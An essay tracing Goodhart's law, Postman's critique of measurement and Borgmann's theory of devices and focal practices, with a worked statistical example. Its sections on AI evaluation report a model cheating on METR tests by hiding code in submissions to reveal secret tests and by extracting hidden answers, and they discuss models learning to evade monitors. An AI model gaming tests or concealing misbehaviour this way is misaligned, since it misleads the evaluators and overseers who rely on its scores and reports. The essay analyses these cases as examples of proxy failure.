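Postman's remedy is to become a "loving resistance fighter". Such a person loves the ideals that once made the United States an example to others, and Postman recalls the Chinese students who put up a model of the Statue of Liberty in Tiananmen Square. She resists mostly through habits of mind. She ignores a poll until she knows what the pollsters asked and why. She does not accept calculation as a substitute for judgment, or efficiency as the main purpose of her relations with other people.

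Postman wanted schools to encourage these habits by teaching every subject as history. A biology class would cover what biologists used to believe as well as what they believe now, so that pupils would see knowledge as something people had argued over. This fits his diagnosis, because education is a sensible place to start if the trouble lies mainly in what people assume.

Postman's advice does less for someone who has no choice about the number. A person may distrust credit scores and still need a good one to get a mortgage. Postman mentions that laws and policies could help, but says little about them before returning to the curriculum. His advice is most useful to people with decisions to make, such as a head teacher who asks what an entrance test left out, or a doctor in 1988 who asked whether anyone had counted the deaths.

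## Optimization pressure and the failure of measures

Some heart drugs of the 1980s suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients. Extra beats had been a reasonable guide to a patient's risk until doctors began to treat the beats themselves. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a similar failure in monetary policy. Central banks had noticed stable relationships between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and had tried to use them to guide policy. Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

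He meant the remark partly as a joke, and the oil shock of 1973 would have upset many economic relationships anyway. But the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities central banks had targeted. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports better evidence from several countries. In each one, the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the measures they didn't target.

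Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin, one of the historians Postman relied on for his account of school marks. Postman's complaint and the popular form of the law therefore both draw partly on the history of examinations, though this doesn't show that either influenced the other.

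### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and the same team can illustrate the other three.

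- *Regressional*: the proxy contains error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. The tallest candidate is probably good at basketball but probably not the best.
- *Extremal*: the usual relationship does not hold at extreme scores. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the person in charge raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal. Thick soles make the players taller but no better.
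- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own manipulate the proxy. Candidates lie about their height.

The remedies differ too. A tape measure catches the liars but is no help with Wadlow.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law was not about the regressional kind, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. This seems right as history. Height predicts skill as well after the team has picked its players as it did before, and the team just expected too much. In the monetary case, the relationship itself changed, apparently because people reacted to the policy. Still, the regressional effect occurs whenever a proxy is imperfect, and it is the easiest kind to calculate.

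### A worked example

Suppose each option has a true value V, and measuring it adds an error E, so the proxy is U = V + E. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An organization measures 1,000 options and chooses the one with the highest U.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. V and E contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any high score is true value and half is luck. The chosen option is therefore worth about 2.3. If the organization could have seen V directly, it would have chosen an option worth about 3.2.

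| Options examined | Best proxy score | True value of that option | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search still helps here, because the true value of the chosen option keeps rising. But the amount by which its score exceeds its true value also grows, roughly tripling as the number of options increases from 10 to a million.

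*Embedded Agency* calls this the form of Goodhart that seems easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" Someone who knows how much V and E vary can halve every score to forecast the true value correctly. This doesn't change the ranking, so the organization still picks the same option, though its value is no longer a surprise. The organization needs a more accurate measure to get closer to 3.2.

### When a harder search does harm

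In the example, where errors are normally distributed, an error above 6 is more than a million times rarer than one above 3. Some errors have a heavy tail, so huge ones are still uncommon but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Under a power law, for instance, an error above 6 might be only four times rarer than one above 3.

Suppose a test measures V perfectly, except that one option in 1,000 has a fault that adds a huge amount to its score. The amount varies so much that the option with the biggest fault wins, whatever its true value. Since the faults are unrelated to V, a faulty option is worth 0 on average.

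An organization that examines 10 options will seldom encounter a faulty one, and the option it picks has an average true value of 1.5. With 100 options, the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000, the chance of at least one faulty option is 63 per cent, and the average drops to 1.2. With 10,000, a faulty option almost certainly wins, so the organization does about as well as if it had picked at random, even though the winning score is higher than in the smaller searches.

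*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting harder on a measure depends on how the measure's errors and the goal are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the normal distribution, extra selection achieves nothing past a certain point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, and extra selection makes things worse.

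For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rule of thumb by which, even when a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent of options may be harmful. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the worked example with normal errors, the correlation is only 0.71, yet searching through a million options is still beneficial. So a designer who knows only that a measure has tracked the goal well in the past does not know how selectively it can be used safely.

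In the faulty test, the true value at worst returns to the average. It can fall below the average if large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. Companies close to bankruptcy, for example, have the strongest reason to invent profits, so an investor who buys whichever company reports the highest profits may end up with one of the worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case like this, in which raising the score drives the true value down to its minimum. Oddly, the true value falls faster when huge errors are rarer, because then only options with almost no true value produce them.

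Majka and El-Mhamdi add a "benign" form, in which the measure stops being informative among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising, as in the worked example with normal errors. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal sinks to its lowest possible value, so by their definition the faulty test is a weak case, even though a harder search does harm. No one can determine from the mathematics which kind of error a real measure has. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask for empirical studies of this, and without them a designer has to guess.

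### An experiment with artificial agents

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often stronger optimization does harm. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in whatever way earns the most numerical reward. The researchers built many small artificial worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross, and gave each a true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one in varying proportions. They raised the optimization pressure by making the agent follow the proxy more strictly and act less randomly.

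In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The proposed explanation is that the agent's possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, with the highest-scoring behaviour at one of its corners. As the pressure grows, the agent moves along the solid's edges towards the corner where the proxy reward is highest. The early part of the route usually raises both rewards, but a later edge may raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

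The percentage depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it does not predict how often commercial systems will fail. Most of the sampled proxies did no damage, which is evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy eventually does. The researchers also worked out a rule for stopping training before the fall, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, which designers outside a laboratory seldom know.

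### Cheating on a test of AI ability

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the problem in language models trained against a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It gives answer length as an example of the causal mechanism. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper predicted no adversarial effects because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but called it "entirely plausible" that later ones could.

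By June 2026, cheating had made one well-known measure of AI models, the time horizon, nearly impossible to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the time horizon by finding the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of doing the task. In one case, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

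| How METR scores the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It believes the model is not far ahead of its rivals, a judgment based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

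A loophole in a test resembles the rare fault that adds a huge amount to a score, and a more capable model is better at finding one. But METR did not establish why this model cheated so often. Training that rewarded high scores is the obvious explanation, although METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks also affects the rate. Which of the three figures matters most depends on the purpose of the test, and more data would not settle that. Someone who wants to know whether the model can write software should count cheating as failure, while someone worried that it could get past security controls might consider the cheating the most informative part of the test.

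METR applies similar reasoning to its own safety checks. It was reassured that the model misbehaved openly, and says it might be more worried by later models that misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of incidents that monitors catch is a proxy for good behaviour, and training a model to lower that number may teach it to hide misbehaviour better. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

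### A benchmark that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experienced engineers had removed problems they considered unfair. Companies began quoting their scores whenever they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting its scores.

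OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. One test required a specific function name that was not in the problem description, so many correct solutions failed. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set. A programmer who solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

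The audit also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, so some of this material must have been in each model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included an option, memorized from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required but the problem did not.

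Postman and Goodhart each explain part of this. The bad tests mismeasured programming ability from the day OpenAI published them, as Postman would have expected, but they mattered little while models were also failing many sound problems. As scores rose, the flawed problems became a larger share of those still unsolved, and further gains increasingly reflected what a model had already seen. This can happen without cheating, because the projects are public and developers train on public code.

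OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken as well. If so, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the tests accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

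OpenAI thus gave up two influential numbers in five months, which fits poorly with Postman's picture of a culture that no longer questions its figures. This is also the kind of correction that Ellul thought technique lacked. But OpenAI lost little by giving up the older score, which by then could hardly rise any further by honest means. Gerald Bouey, a governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said that his bank dropped its monetary targets because they had stopped working, and OpenAI could say much the same. Its main remedy is better benchmarks, as Ellul would have predicted, but it also praises a benchmark that brings back some human judgment by having trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole.

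### What each author anticipated

The worry about AI rests on three premises: a system pursues a measure that differs from the goal, it searches hard enough to find options nobody had considered, and the difference matters more the harder it searches. If these hold, the score keeps rising while the goal suffers. An author anticipated this argument only if they described the same causes and steps under similar conditions.

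Postman held a stronger version of the opening premise. He thought a number could misdescribe a person before anyone tried to raise it, so his objection to IQ scores would stand even if no child ever practised for the test. He did not anticipate the argument, because he had no account of how pressure turns a good measure into a bad one. But he did question its mathematical assumption that V is a number. If a school has no answer to how much writing should count against problem-solving, there is no single V for its test scores to differ from.

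Ellul's account of rivalry and the search for the "one best means" explains why people optimize a measure so hard, which Goodhart's law does not. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) similarly argues that business practices and the online environment make the failures of metrics worse. But Ellul usually assumed that the winning method was the most efficient one. He feared that technique would succeed and that people would stop asking what it was for, whereas people whose measure fails under Goodhart's law still know what they wanted and can see that they did not get it.

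Ellul's example of the housing estates comes closer to Goodhart's law, but he blamed the planners for not taking in information about the tenants, rather than a measure that had stopped working. He anticipated the pressure to optimize and the difficulty of stopping, but not that the measure itself would fail.

Illich came closer with his argument that a growing school can use up the time in which people would have learned on their own. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that has the same structure. Under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of the things that matter can do unlimited harm, because the things it includes use up resources that the omitted ones need. Illich described the cause, the steps and the eventual reversal, so he anticipated this one variant of the argument, though for growing institutions rather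 than machines that search.

The closest forerunner is Norbert Wiener rather than any of these three. He was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to a draughts program that learned enough in 10 to 20 hours of play and training to beat the man who had written it. He expected armies to train similar machines on war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

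Wiener compared machines that pursue a programmed goal to the magic in fairy tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In Wiener's more ordinary example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and goes bankrupt. Because a machine may act too fast for its owner to step in, Wiener argued, people should make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

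Wiener described how machines that learn could pursue a mistaken purpose through unforeseen strategies and cause harm. His warning was also influential, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019), a well-known book on the risks of AI. But Wiener's argument lacked the premise that the difference between a proxy and the goal matters more as the machine searches harder for a high score. The bottle factory owner's instruction was bad from the first day, and he could have noticed this by thinking about his warehouse. A proxy can instead agree with the goal in every test its designer runs, and fail only once the machine has become good enough at raising the score.

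## Borgmann's distinction between things and devices

Borgmann thought that people who replaced a stove with central heating lost something, even though the new system normally gave them the warmth they asked for and wanted. The stove had also given them things that nobody would have thought to ask for. His concern differs from Wiener's, which was that machines would do what people asked for instead of what they wanted.

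### Availability

People expect modern technology to free them from toil and enrich their lives. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, Borgmann (1984) combines these hopes in the idea of availability. He calls a good available when it is instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy.

Warmth in Montana in the 1880s was not instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe or easy. Before anyone could light the morning fire, somebody had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, and haul and stack the wood. Some rooms were unheated, as were sleighs and many shops. People could burn themselves or set fire to the house. The fire also needed constant attention from someone who knew how to keep it going.

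Borgmann calls the stove a *thing* and the heating system that replaced it a *device*. A thing, in his sense, is inseparable from its surroundings and from the skilled, bodily and social activity of using it, which he calls engagement. A device supplies one good and relieves its user of everything else. He calls that good the *commodity*, or informally "what a device is there for", such as warmth from a boiler, transport from a car, or a meal from a frozen packet. Whatever produces the commodity is the *machinery*.

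A commodity in this sense need not be for sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts vegetables at a farmers' market, which are sold but stay connected to a place and a community, with a drive-through burger with no sign of where the beef came from. Borgmann called this loss of context moral commodification.

### The stove and the boiler

In Borgmann's account, the cold stove marked the morning, and the day began as its heat spread. The father cut logs, the mother lit the fire and the children kept it fed, so each had a recognized place in the household. The work taught skills and kept everyone aware of the season. The family also rested around the stove, which made it the centre of the house.

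A central heating plant produces only warmth. A fuel company replaces the father's work of sawing firewood, a thermostat replaces the mother's work of watching the fire, and pipes carry the heat to people wherever they are.

The machinery tends to disappear from view because users don't want to tend it. A furnace they can see, hear or smell probably also needs their attention, so engineers shrink it, seal it or put it in the basement. Borgmann saw the same development in television. Early sets were bulky and had small, blurred pictures, and he thought the limit would be a set the size of a matchbox with a picture as large and sharp as anyone liked.

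People used means to reach ends long before devices existed, but Borgmann argues that devices differ in two ways. First, the means can change completely while the end stays the same. A quartz watch with a digital display can replace one with a spring and hands without confusing anyone. Second, the end is prominent while the means are hidden and unfamiliar. A feudal lord could also enjoy a fire without chopping wood, but he had to deal with his servants' moods, disobedience and illnesses, whereas the owner of a boiler doesn't have to know anyone to heat a house.

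### Sturt's wheelwright's shop

Borgmann shows how much can disappear in a change like that from stove to boiler, even if the boiler seems to be just a better stove. His example is George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights, who described his trade in *The Wheelwright's Shop* (1923).

Sturt looked for trees that had grown in the curves he would need, sometimes for orders years ahead. He fitted each wagon to the soil of a particular farm, the steepness of a hill and the customer's choice of horse, often to a sixteenth of an inch. He charged the customary price, without calculating costs and profits, and repaired wagons that would last a lifetime.

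Then Sturt had to bring in machines, which could "drive, with relentless unintelligence, through every resistance". During the First World War, merchants cut timber in the wrong season and sold it before it had dried. The work became less interesting to his men, though he admitted that its results were "far more sure". A workman now earned more than Sturt had once made as an employer. Sturt felt that he had become more of a capitalist and his men had become machine hands.

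Sturt's account shows the loss from the maker's side. A farmer might be just as happy with a machine-made wagon, but its maker no longer needed to know the farmer's hill. Sturt owned the business, though, so his report of "kindly feeling" between master and men gives the master's view. It would be useful to know what the men thought of the higher wages.

### Technical education

One objection is that people feel cut off from devices only because nobody has taught them how devices work. Borgmann replies that much of the machinery leaves an owner nothing to do, however well she understands it. She cannot mend a paper napkin or a disposable pen, stainless steel needs no polishing, and the circuits on a microchip are too small and dense to repair. He adds that people who call a computer "friendly" are describing how wide the gap has become between a function anyone can use and machinery almost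 nobody understands.

Borgmann grants that education would make much of this machinery intelligible. But the owner would only understand it, without caring for it or using any skill on it. It would also remain anonymous, because studying a circuit reveals nothing about the character of its designer or the region it came from. Having a job does not solve the problem either, since he thinks work has also come to follow the pattern of the device.

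Part of this reply describes design decisions that manufacturers could change. The Dutch company Fairphone, for example, sells a phone whose screen the owner can replace with a screwdriver. The owner still can't repair the chip, but is more involved with the phone than Borgmann's account would suggest.

### Who lit the fire

Borgmann acknowledges that people often found the work a stove required burdensome, but he says little about how unevenly they shared it. The mother in his example presumably got up first, to a freezing kitchen. Fires could also do harm that his list of marks barely covers. The World Health Organization estimates that smoke from household fuels killed about 3.2 million people in 2020, mostly in poorer countries.

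Borgmann could answer the objection about smoke, since he distinguished bad burdens, such as cholera, from good ones, such as preparing a meal to share. The objection about the division of labour is harder for him to answer. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that new household technology mainly reduced the work of men and children. With a gas cooker, nobody had to chop or carry wood, but someone still had to cook and clean. The sociologist Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

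These findings support Borgmann's claim that devices broke up the family's shared work. They also suggest that much of the work remained and that one person was left to do it alone.

Another critic, Myron Tuman, doubted that anyone could reconcile progressive social aims with the family around the stove. Borgmann (2002), in *Response to My Readers*, answered that he counted as a family any two or more people who had committed to a shared life, including two women or two men. He thought the law should protect such families, while example and education should encourage them to eat together. His answer explains who counts as a family but not who has to do the household work.

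### Devices that engage people

Verbeek (2002) argues in *Devices of Engagement* that Borgmann uses "engagement" for both exertion and meaningful activity. Devices reduce exertion, but a tap need not make people's lives less meaningful. They fetched water because they needed it, not for its own sake as someone might play the piano.

Verbeek also gives examples of devices that increase engagement. Students who share a house and move often can keep playing the piano because an electronic one is portable and has a headphone socket. A CD lets a listener compare several performances of the same piece by Bach. A microwave can even give a cook more to do, if she uses it to prepare separate portions, one with extra pepper and another without salt. Verbeek replaces Borgmann's opposition between things and devices with the proposal that every technology mediates people's contact with the world, strengthening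 some kinds of contact and weakening others.

The distinction is sound, but Verbeek also says that devices threaten meaningful activities only indirectly, by encouraging an attitude of consumption. Central heating has a more direct effect. A family with one warm room will spend winter evenings in it, whether or not anyone enjoyed cutting the wood. Once every bedroom is warm, they need some other reason to sit together. They scatter because the whole house is warm, even if their attitude to consumption hasn't changed.

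Borgmann said he agreed "entirely" with the proposal about mediation. In his 1984 book, he had already allowed for technology that demands skill, such as skis and racing bicycles, which he called instruments. But he disputed how much Verbeek's examples proved. He imagined a Dutch visitor who criticizes American foreign aid and a host who responds by producing the cancelled cheques of three friends who give generously to Oxfam. The cheques are genuine, but they don't refute the criticism. Similarly, examples of people using devices well don't show how most people use them.

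The reply is fair, but it changes what Borgmann has to prove. If every engaging technology counts as an instrument, then devices disengage people by definition, and the question becomes how much of life they fill. Americans aged 15 and over watched television for an average of 2.7 hours a day in 2023, about half their leisure time, according to the government's time-use survey. That looks like Borgmann's pattern, although some of those hours were no doubt spent watching football with friends, which is one of Verbeek's examples.

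Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, complains that critics such as Lewis Mumford drew their evidence from books and never asked how people lived with new machines. Borgmann looked more closely at everyday life than most of these critics, but his account of the stove doesn't draw on surveys or diaries either.

### Telephones and networks

Borgmann lists the telephone as a device whose commodity is communication. Michelfelder (2010), in *Technological ethics in a different voice*, uses a study of women's telephone calls to argue that an object can be a device without doing the damage he predicts. The telephone's hidden machinery does not stop people from using it to build relationships. She thinks devices can also support focal practices, the skilled and often shared activities that Borgmann valued, if people use them in a context of "narrative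 and tradition". A daughter's call to her mother every Sunday might be one such use.

Communication is also an odd commodity. A boiler can warm someone who lives alone, but a telephone provides conversation only if another person answers, and that person may be busy or upset. The caller is spared the walk but still has to deal with the other person's moods, just as Borgmann's feudal lord had to deal with those of his servants. Borgmann's description of the device therefore fits the telephone's wires much better than the call.

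In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg describes users who changed what a technology was for. Engineers built the French Teletel network to distribute information, but users were soon using it heavily to flirt. In 1995 he studied an online group for people affected by ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. About 500 patients and carers read the discussions, and dozens took part. They wrote frankly about dying and sex, and he thinks the medium may have made this easier. They also sent the national ALS society a list of priorities.

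Borgmann says that people linked through screens become experiences that others can turn on and off. Feenberg replies that critics compare the most memorable in-person conversations with the worst ones on a screen. He also accuses Borgmann of essentialism, or treating technology as if it had a single fixed nature. A critic who sees technology this way can ask people to use fewer devices but has no reason to ask for better ones.

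By 2002 Borgmann was praising Feenberg's later work on how ordinary citizens adapt technologies against their designers' intentions, which he said gave some reason for hope. Teletel's users had given the same machinery a new end, whereas replacing a mechanical watch with a quartz one changes the machinery but keeps the end. Borgmann could have pointed out that Teletel's machinery stayed as hidden as before, but the ends of a device are still less stable than he had claimed, at least when people can use it to reach one another.

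### Whether a chatbot is a device

A chatbot has most of the marks of availability. It usually answers within seconds, on any phone with a connection, and typing a question takes little skill. Its safety is more doubtful. Users don't risk burns, as they would with a fire, but in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

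A chatbot's commodity is harder to identify, since the same program will suggest a recipe, correct some code or keep someone company. This variety does not make it a thing, although Borgmann says that a thing always provides more than one commodity. The stove brought warmth, work and company together in one place and routine, whereas a chatbot supplies its goods separately to people who need never meet.

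The machinery is hidden, and a company can replace the model behind the same text box. For many purposes, users will hardly notice. But the users who wanted GPT-4o back did not see it the way most people see a boiler, as an interchangeable means to an end.

Conversation appears to make a chatbot more like a thing, because the user has to pay attention and respond. But it also makes the chatbot a purer device than the telephone, because the user can have a conversation without the demands of another person, who might be busy or upset. A student who asks a chatbot to criticize her essay and then spends the evening rewriting it is using the chatbot more as one of Borgmann's instruments, because her effort goes into the essay. Whether a chatbot is a device therefore depends partly on what a person does with its answers.

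Some evidence suggests that chatbots replace contact between people. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. The programmers presumably still got answers, but fewer of them dealt with other programmers to get them.

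Even a chatbot's developers can explain only part of how it reaches an answer. This fits Borgmann's definition, which concerns what the user needs to know. He had already written that only a handful of people knew microcircuits in detail, and in an endnote he cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's claim that certain programs had become impossible to understand. The developers' limited understanding also strengthens his reply about education, because someone can learn in an engineering course how developers train a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

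A chatbot's opacity is hard to reconcile with Borgmann's claim that hiding the machinery and relieving the user go together. The owner of a boiler can ignore it because it works reliably and she can feel whether the room is warm. A chatbot's user may not be able to tell whether an answer is true by reading it, and she can't inspect the reasoning that produced it. If the answer matters, she has to check it, so the hidden machinery gives her more work.

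*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts that such checking will become the main constraint on office work as AI makes text easy to produce. The paper also places typing between Borgmann's thing and his device. Typists no longer had to form letters by hand, but they still had to put their thoughts in order, word by word. The paper argues that writing reaches the last stage of the device paradigm when someone can state an intention aloud and receive a finished document.

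This combines dictating a text with letting an AI compose it, and the two need not occur together. Henry James composed his late novels by dictating them to a typist. A writer who replaces her keyboard with speech recognition still chooses her words. She gives up that work only if she also lets the AI compose the text, which she could do just as easily by typing a request.

A manager who asks for a report and forwards it unread is treating the AI fully as a device. If she checks each claim, she is working again and needs to know the subject. The typing paper draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler to warn that people who stop writing reports may gradually lose the ability to judge them. It does not measure how quickly this would happen, but the idea is plausible for skills that people learn mainly by practice. Sturt thought working timber with an axe or a plane revealed qualities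 in the wood that a wheelwright could hardly discover in any other way.

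## Focal practices as a measure of the good life amid automated abundance

Sturt learned about timber because he had wagons to sell. If machines can build the wagon, cook the dinner and write the report, people who want that kind of knowledge have to look for it in work that nobody needs them to do. Borgmann thought they should look for it there, and that a good life centres on such an activity.

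Borgmann took the word "focal" from *focus*, the Latin for hearth. In *Prime time*, an interview by Wood (2003), he says that a *focal thing* has a "commanding presence" and engages a person's body and mind, as well as engaging her with other people. A *focal practice* is the committed activity centred on that thing. A guitar is a focal thing, and learning to play it is a focal practice. He pairs the trout with fly-fishing and the wilderness with hiking in the same way. Such things centre a person's life because she knows what comes first when two plans clash.

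Running and the shared meal are Borgmann's best-known examples of focal practices. *How Technology Co-opted the Good* (Talbott, 1998) quotes a passage in which the runner enjoys her own strength, feels the hills, the wind and the heat, and reaches the limit of her endurance among people who wish her well. The culture of the table, as Borgmann called it, includes cooking, setting the table, and eating and talking without hurry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires skill, patience and friendship, and focal practices often involve tedium and discomfort.

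### Why a practice needs resolve

Borgmann told Wood that a "moral threshold" keeps people from a family dinner. The food and the table are within reach, but cooking and getting everyone to sit down is a bother. Television has a low threshold and, he thought, a low reward, since people get up after two hours of it feeling worse than before.

Borgmann thought people need to commit to a focal practice once and arrange their lives around it, rather than rely on willpower every evening. After a day's work, with a comfortable chair at hand and friends who take the easy option, they would need "superhuman strength" to keep refusing it. Two parents might agree to eat with their children at seven whatever anyone feels like, and move the television to an inconvenient room. When one of them weakens, the other can insist. Some dinners will be a chore from start to finish, but an established practice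 survives them.

Borgmann said that a practice dies if people keep it up out of guilt or obligation, which seems to contradict the advice to commit to one. He probably meant that the commitment has to serve something a person already loves. A violinist who plays scales on a bad day because she loves music is likely to go on playing. A father who serves dinner at seven because he has read that it improves exam results will stop if he later reads that it doesn't. Borgmann's own father loved gardening and had his four children weed and cut the grass. None of them enjoyed it, but they all grew vegetables as adults. One family proves little, but it shows why Borgmann trusted example more than instruction.

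### Testimony instead of proof

A doctor who recommends running by citing its effect on blood pressure makes it a means to health, and the patient could reasonably ask for a pill instead. Borgmann wanted a way to recommend running itself, which he called *deictic discourse*, from the Greek for "to show". In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk* (2019), he says that this discourse must give up the distinction between means and ends, and can convey a focal thing "only through testimony and appeal".

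A runner who tells her neighbour what the hill was like on Sunday and invites her to come next week is offering testimony rather than proof, but the neighbour can go and see for herself. One miserable run doesn't count against that testimony, though, because Borgmann expects focal practices to be hard to take up. If the neighbour still hates running after three months, the runner ought to accept that as testimony too and conclude that running is not for her neighbour.

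### Devices in the background

Borgmann wanted people to keep their devices but move them to the "background or periphery" of their practices. As Talbott explains, a backpacker values modern equipment more than most people do, because it lets her live in the wild with little to carry. Her love of the wilderness also gives her a reason to oppose technology that would spoil it. Borgmann thought someone who plays an instrument would gratefully watch the best performers on television and have no use for trivial programmes.

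Borgmann proposed an economy with two sectors. Automated industry would continue to make cars, appliances and machine tools, and to run the utilities. Small local firms would supply food, furniture, clothing, health care and lessons in music or sport, and the government would favour them through taxes and credit until their prices were relatively low.

Subsidising hand-made goods to match factory prices would be expensive, and automation would increase the expense. Suppose a hand-made chair takes 20 hours at £20 an hour and a factory sells a similar one for £80. Leaving out materials, the government would have to pay £320 to make the prices equal. If better machines cut the factory's price to £40, the subsidy would rise to £360, because the joiner's labour would still cost £400. Lessons are a better candidate for support, since the pupil wants to acquire the skill and no factory can acquire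 it for her.

### The argument and three hard cases

Borgmann's case for protecting focal practices depends on four premises:

1. A good life needs engagement with something that makes demands.
2. Devices remove demands.
3. Once devices supply plenty of everything, nobody needs a practice in order to be warm, fed or entertained.
4. Consumption and practices compete for the same time and attention.

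Practices will therefore survive only if people choose and protect them. *Focal Things* (2012) quotes Borgmann's wording of the fourth premise, that "if one expands, the other must shrink".

The Swedish physician Hans Rosling liked to describe the day his mother got a washing machine. She loaded it, took him to the library, and began reading to him and teaching herself English. The machine spared her the washing and gave her time to read, so devices do not always compete with focal practices. Borgmann would have approved, because he thought devices should lift real burdens, but he objected when people spent the freed hours watching television.

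Some devices let disabled people take on demanding activities. A man whose legs are paralysed can race in a lightweight wheelchair, which removes one obstacle and exposes him to hills, wind and the limits of his endurance. Borgmann allowed for this, writing that technology frees people from "accidental" limits, such as poor health or lack of equipment, so that they can meet the "genuine limits" of their endurance and fortitude, and "fail where we ought to fail". The premise that devices do harm by removing demands should therefore apply only to devices that remove the demand that made the activity worth doing.

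Runners already have to decide which limits in their sport are genuine and which are accidental. In 2021 the winner of the Vienna marathon was disqualified because his soles were a centimetre too thick. The rules allow springy shoes with soles up to four centimetres thick, and a race in which everyone wore them would still be a race. No fact about the human body puts the boundary at four centimetres, but runners need some boundary and their governing body chose that one.

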